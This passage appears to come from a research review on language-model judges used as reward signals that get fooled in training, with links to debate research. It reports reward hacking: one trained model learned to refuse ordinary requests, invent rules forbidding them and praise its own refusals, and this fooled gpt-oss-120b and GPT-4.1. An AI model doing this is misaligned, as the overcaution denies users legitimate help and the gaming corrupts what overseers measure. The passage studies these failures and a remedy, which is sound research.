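| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.83 | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.67 | 30% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.99 | 2% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.85 | 21% |

Within each family, the larger judge was harder to fool, but judges of similar size from different families differed widely. Across all twelve pairings of model and judge, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training ended up less deeply fooled. The link between this ability and how quickly they were fooled is less clear. In one comparison, the judge with the larger advantage over its model was fooled 3.5 times sooner, which counts against the gap explanation, but twelve pairings were too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Nearly all the judges were at least as large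 as the models they judged, whereas debate is meant for judges weaker than the debaters.

The answers that fooled the judges contained ordinary errors. In one problem, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The model set out the steps correctly but added the numbers to get 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the answer.

More reasoning by the judge doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then used them to train other models on general tasks with no single right answer. Judges that scored without reasoning were badly exploited at every size, and the models they trained earned nearly perfect scores from them but low ones from gpt-oss-120b. When the judges reasoned first, imitating gpt-oss-120b's own reasoning,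 the models they trained earned high scores from both the judges and gpt-oss-120b.

When the researchers read the outputs, they found that the best-scoring model had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent rules that forbade them and praise its own refusal. This trick still worked on gpt-oss-120b after the researchers rewrote its instructions to guard against it. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a popular benchmark. GPT-4.1 preferred the model's creative writing to that of a much stronger model about 90 percent of the time.

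Tests of the judges before training gave little warning of how the trained models would turn out. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters agreed with gpt-oss-120b slightly less often than a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason, yet training against the two judges produced completely different models. The result also matters for debate research, because Kenton and colleagues suggest using a stronger model in place of true answers when they extend their experiments to tasks that can't be scored automatically. If debaters learn a trick that fools the stronger model as well, the trick will be recorded as an improvement. A critic might expose such tricks, but the models Liu and colleagues trained had no opponent.

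Zhou found one remedy that worked, which was to make the judge commit to its own answer before judging. The judge then accepted only 1.2 percent of the wrong answers. Telling it to recompute the answer made little difference, and it still accepted 72 percent. A judge that solved each problem independently also stayed reliable throughout training when it was used as the reward.

But this judge could solve nearly all the problems because, unlike the model it was judging, it could reason. If a judge accepts only answers that match its own, its chance of accepting a wrong one is no higher than its own error rate. It will also reject all the right answers it couldn't have found by itself, which are the ones it needs debaters for.
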